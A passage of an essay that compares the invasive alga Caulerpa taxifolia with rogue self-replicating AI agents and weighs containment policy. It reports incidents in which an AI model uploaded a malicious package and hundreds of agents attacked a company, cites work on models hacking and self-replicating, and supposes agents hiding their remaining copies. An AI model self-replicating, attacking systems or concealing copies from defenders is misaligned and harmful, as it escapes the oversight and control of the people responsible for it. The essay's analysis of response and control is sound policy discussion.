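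Some people may want such systems to spread. Aquarium owners released the alga carelessly, and nobody is known to have planted it on purpose. *On the loose* reports conversations with people, some of them wealthy, who say they intend to release swarms of independent agents. If they mean it, a successful eradication might last only until the next release. California has a milder version of this problem, since people emptying their aquaria could reintroduce the alga.

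The alga needed only light and seabed, while a large AI model needs specialised chips, electricity and somebody to pay for them. Hyperdimensional calls this cost the only intrinsic limit on how far agents can multiply. The need for hardware also gives defenders fewer places to watch, because most owners of suitable hardware would soon notice a large model running on it. Achiam likewise doubts that any rogue AIs existing today would last long without human help.

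This limit may weaken. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* predicts that each generation of models will bring self-replication closer to cheap, common hardware. Defenders' options also depend on how the agents get access to a model. If the agents use stolen keys to a commercial service, the provider can cancel the keys, but no provider can switch off an open-weight model running on hacked machines, so defenders have to find each machine.

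Defenders of software can also repair many computers at once, whereas France had no comparable way to make its seabed unsuitable for *Caulerpa*. When an Anthropic model uploaded a malicious package in 2026, the registry automatically removed it, which ended further downloads. But a repair works only where people install it, so the Slammer worm could still spread through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched.

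Deleting a program also doesn't scatter pieces of it, as pulling up the alga does. A quick, clumsy first response is therefore less likely to make matters worse, unless the system detects it and hides its remaining copies.

### Can people correct mistakes afterwards?

Carlsbad gives some support to the case for responding to failures rather than trying to prevent them all. The alga spread through the lagoon for at least four years before anyone noticed it, and the Californians still eradicated it. Gruetzemacher thinks preparing for such failures is politically easier than slowing AI development. Besides response plans, he recommends stronger food supplies, medicine supplies and power grids, because officials are more likely to order an emergency shutdown if they know people can survive it. *On the loose* goes further and argues that independent agents are inevitable, that no regulation will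 prevent them, and that more open-weight models might help people defend themselves.

The essay also opposes banning all independent agents, since a ban might push the harmless ones into crime. The aquarium trade offers a partial test of bans. Some southern Californian shops still sold the alga after the federal listing, and the ban came too late to keep it out of the lagoon. But the ban gave officials grounds to act when divers found the alga, which helped a good deal. A rule against unauthorised copying by AI systems could be useful in the same way, even if not everyone obeyed it.

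Another reading of Carlsbad is that the response worked because the Californians could learn from the earlier failure to stop the alga in the Mediterranean. Because of that failure, the strain was on the federal list and the Californians knew how to treat it as an emergency. On this view, Monaco is the better guide to a new kind of AI harm, since the people who meet it first will have no earlier disaster to learn from.

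The events of July 2026 fit this reading fairly well. OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic to find three incidents of its own. One company learned from another's failure, with far less harm than the Mediterranean invasion caused. This is a good reason to publish the details of small failures, but not to rely on them for warning, because the first serious outbreak might not stay within one company or region.

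Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. He offers measures to prevent the second kind but no plan for responding to it. Carlsbad was costly but recoverable, so it is evidence that an organised response can work on the first kind. We can't infer from it which kind of problem a future AI system will be.

The Mediterranean case also suggests that fears about AI agents could prove exaggerated. The alga spread much more slowly than scientists had forecast and then declined with little human help, so a large campaign in the late 1990s might have been mostly a waste of money. *On the loose* itself acknowledges that independent agents may struggle to earn enough to pay for their computing, which would keep their numbers comparatively low.

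Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, finds the reaction to the OpenAI incident overheated. He thinks online commentators were "long primed" to see it as the escape of a superintelligent AI, and he objects to talk of secret AI civilisations. The "killer alga" headlines are a reasonable precedent for his complaint. But the alga did smother other seaweeds where it grew thickly, and hundreds of agents did attack a company. People can reject the word "civilisation" and still want to know why the company running the agents didn't notice the attack.

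The chance of a natural decline is also a weak reason to wait. Nobody could have predicted that *C. taxifolia* would fade while its relative *C. cylindracea* kept spreading, and no better method of prediction exists for AI agents.

False alarms are a stronger objection, especially to automatic responses. Suppose one alert in a hundred is real and each alert pauses a company's tests for an hour. The company would lose a hundred hours of testing for each real outbreak caught, which a large developer could probably tolerate. If each alert instead shut down a country's data centres for an hour, officials would soon switch the alert system off. Gruetzemacher's most severe measures include cutting off electricity, which could kill people who depend on medical equipment. Pausing one company's tests can reasonably be automatic, like removing a square metre of unfamiliar seaweed, but cutting off a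 region's power needs much better evidence and a person accountable for the decision.
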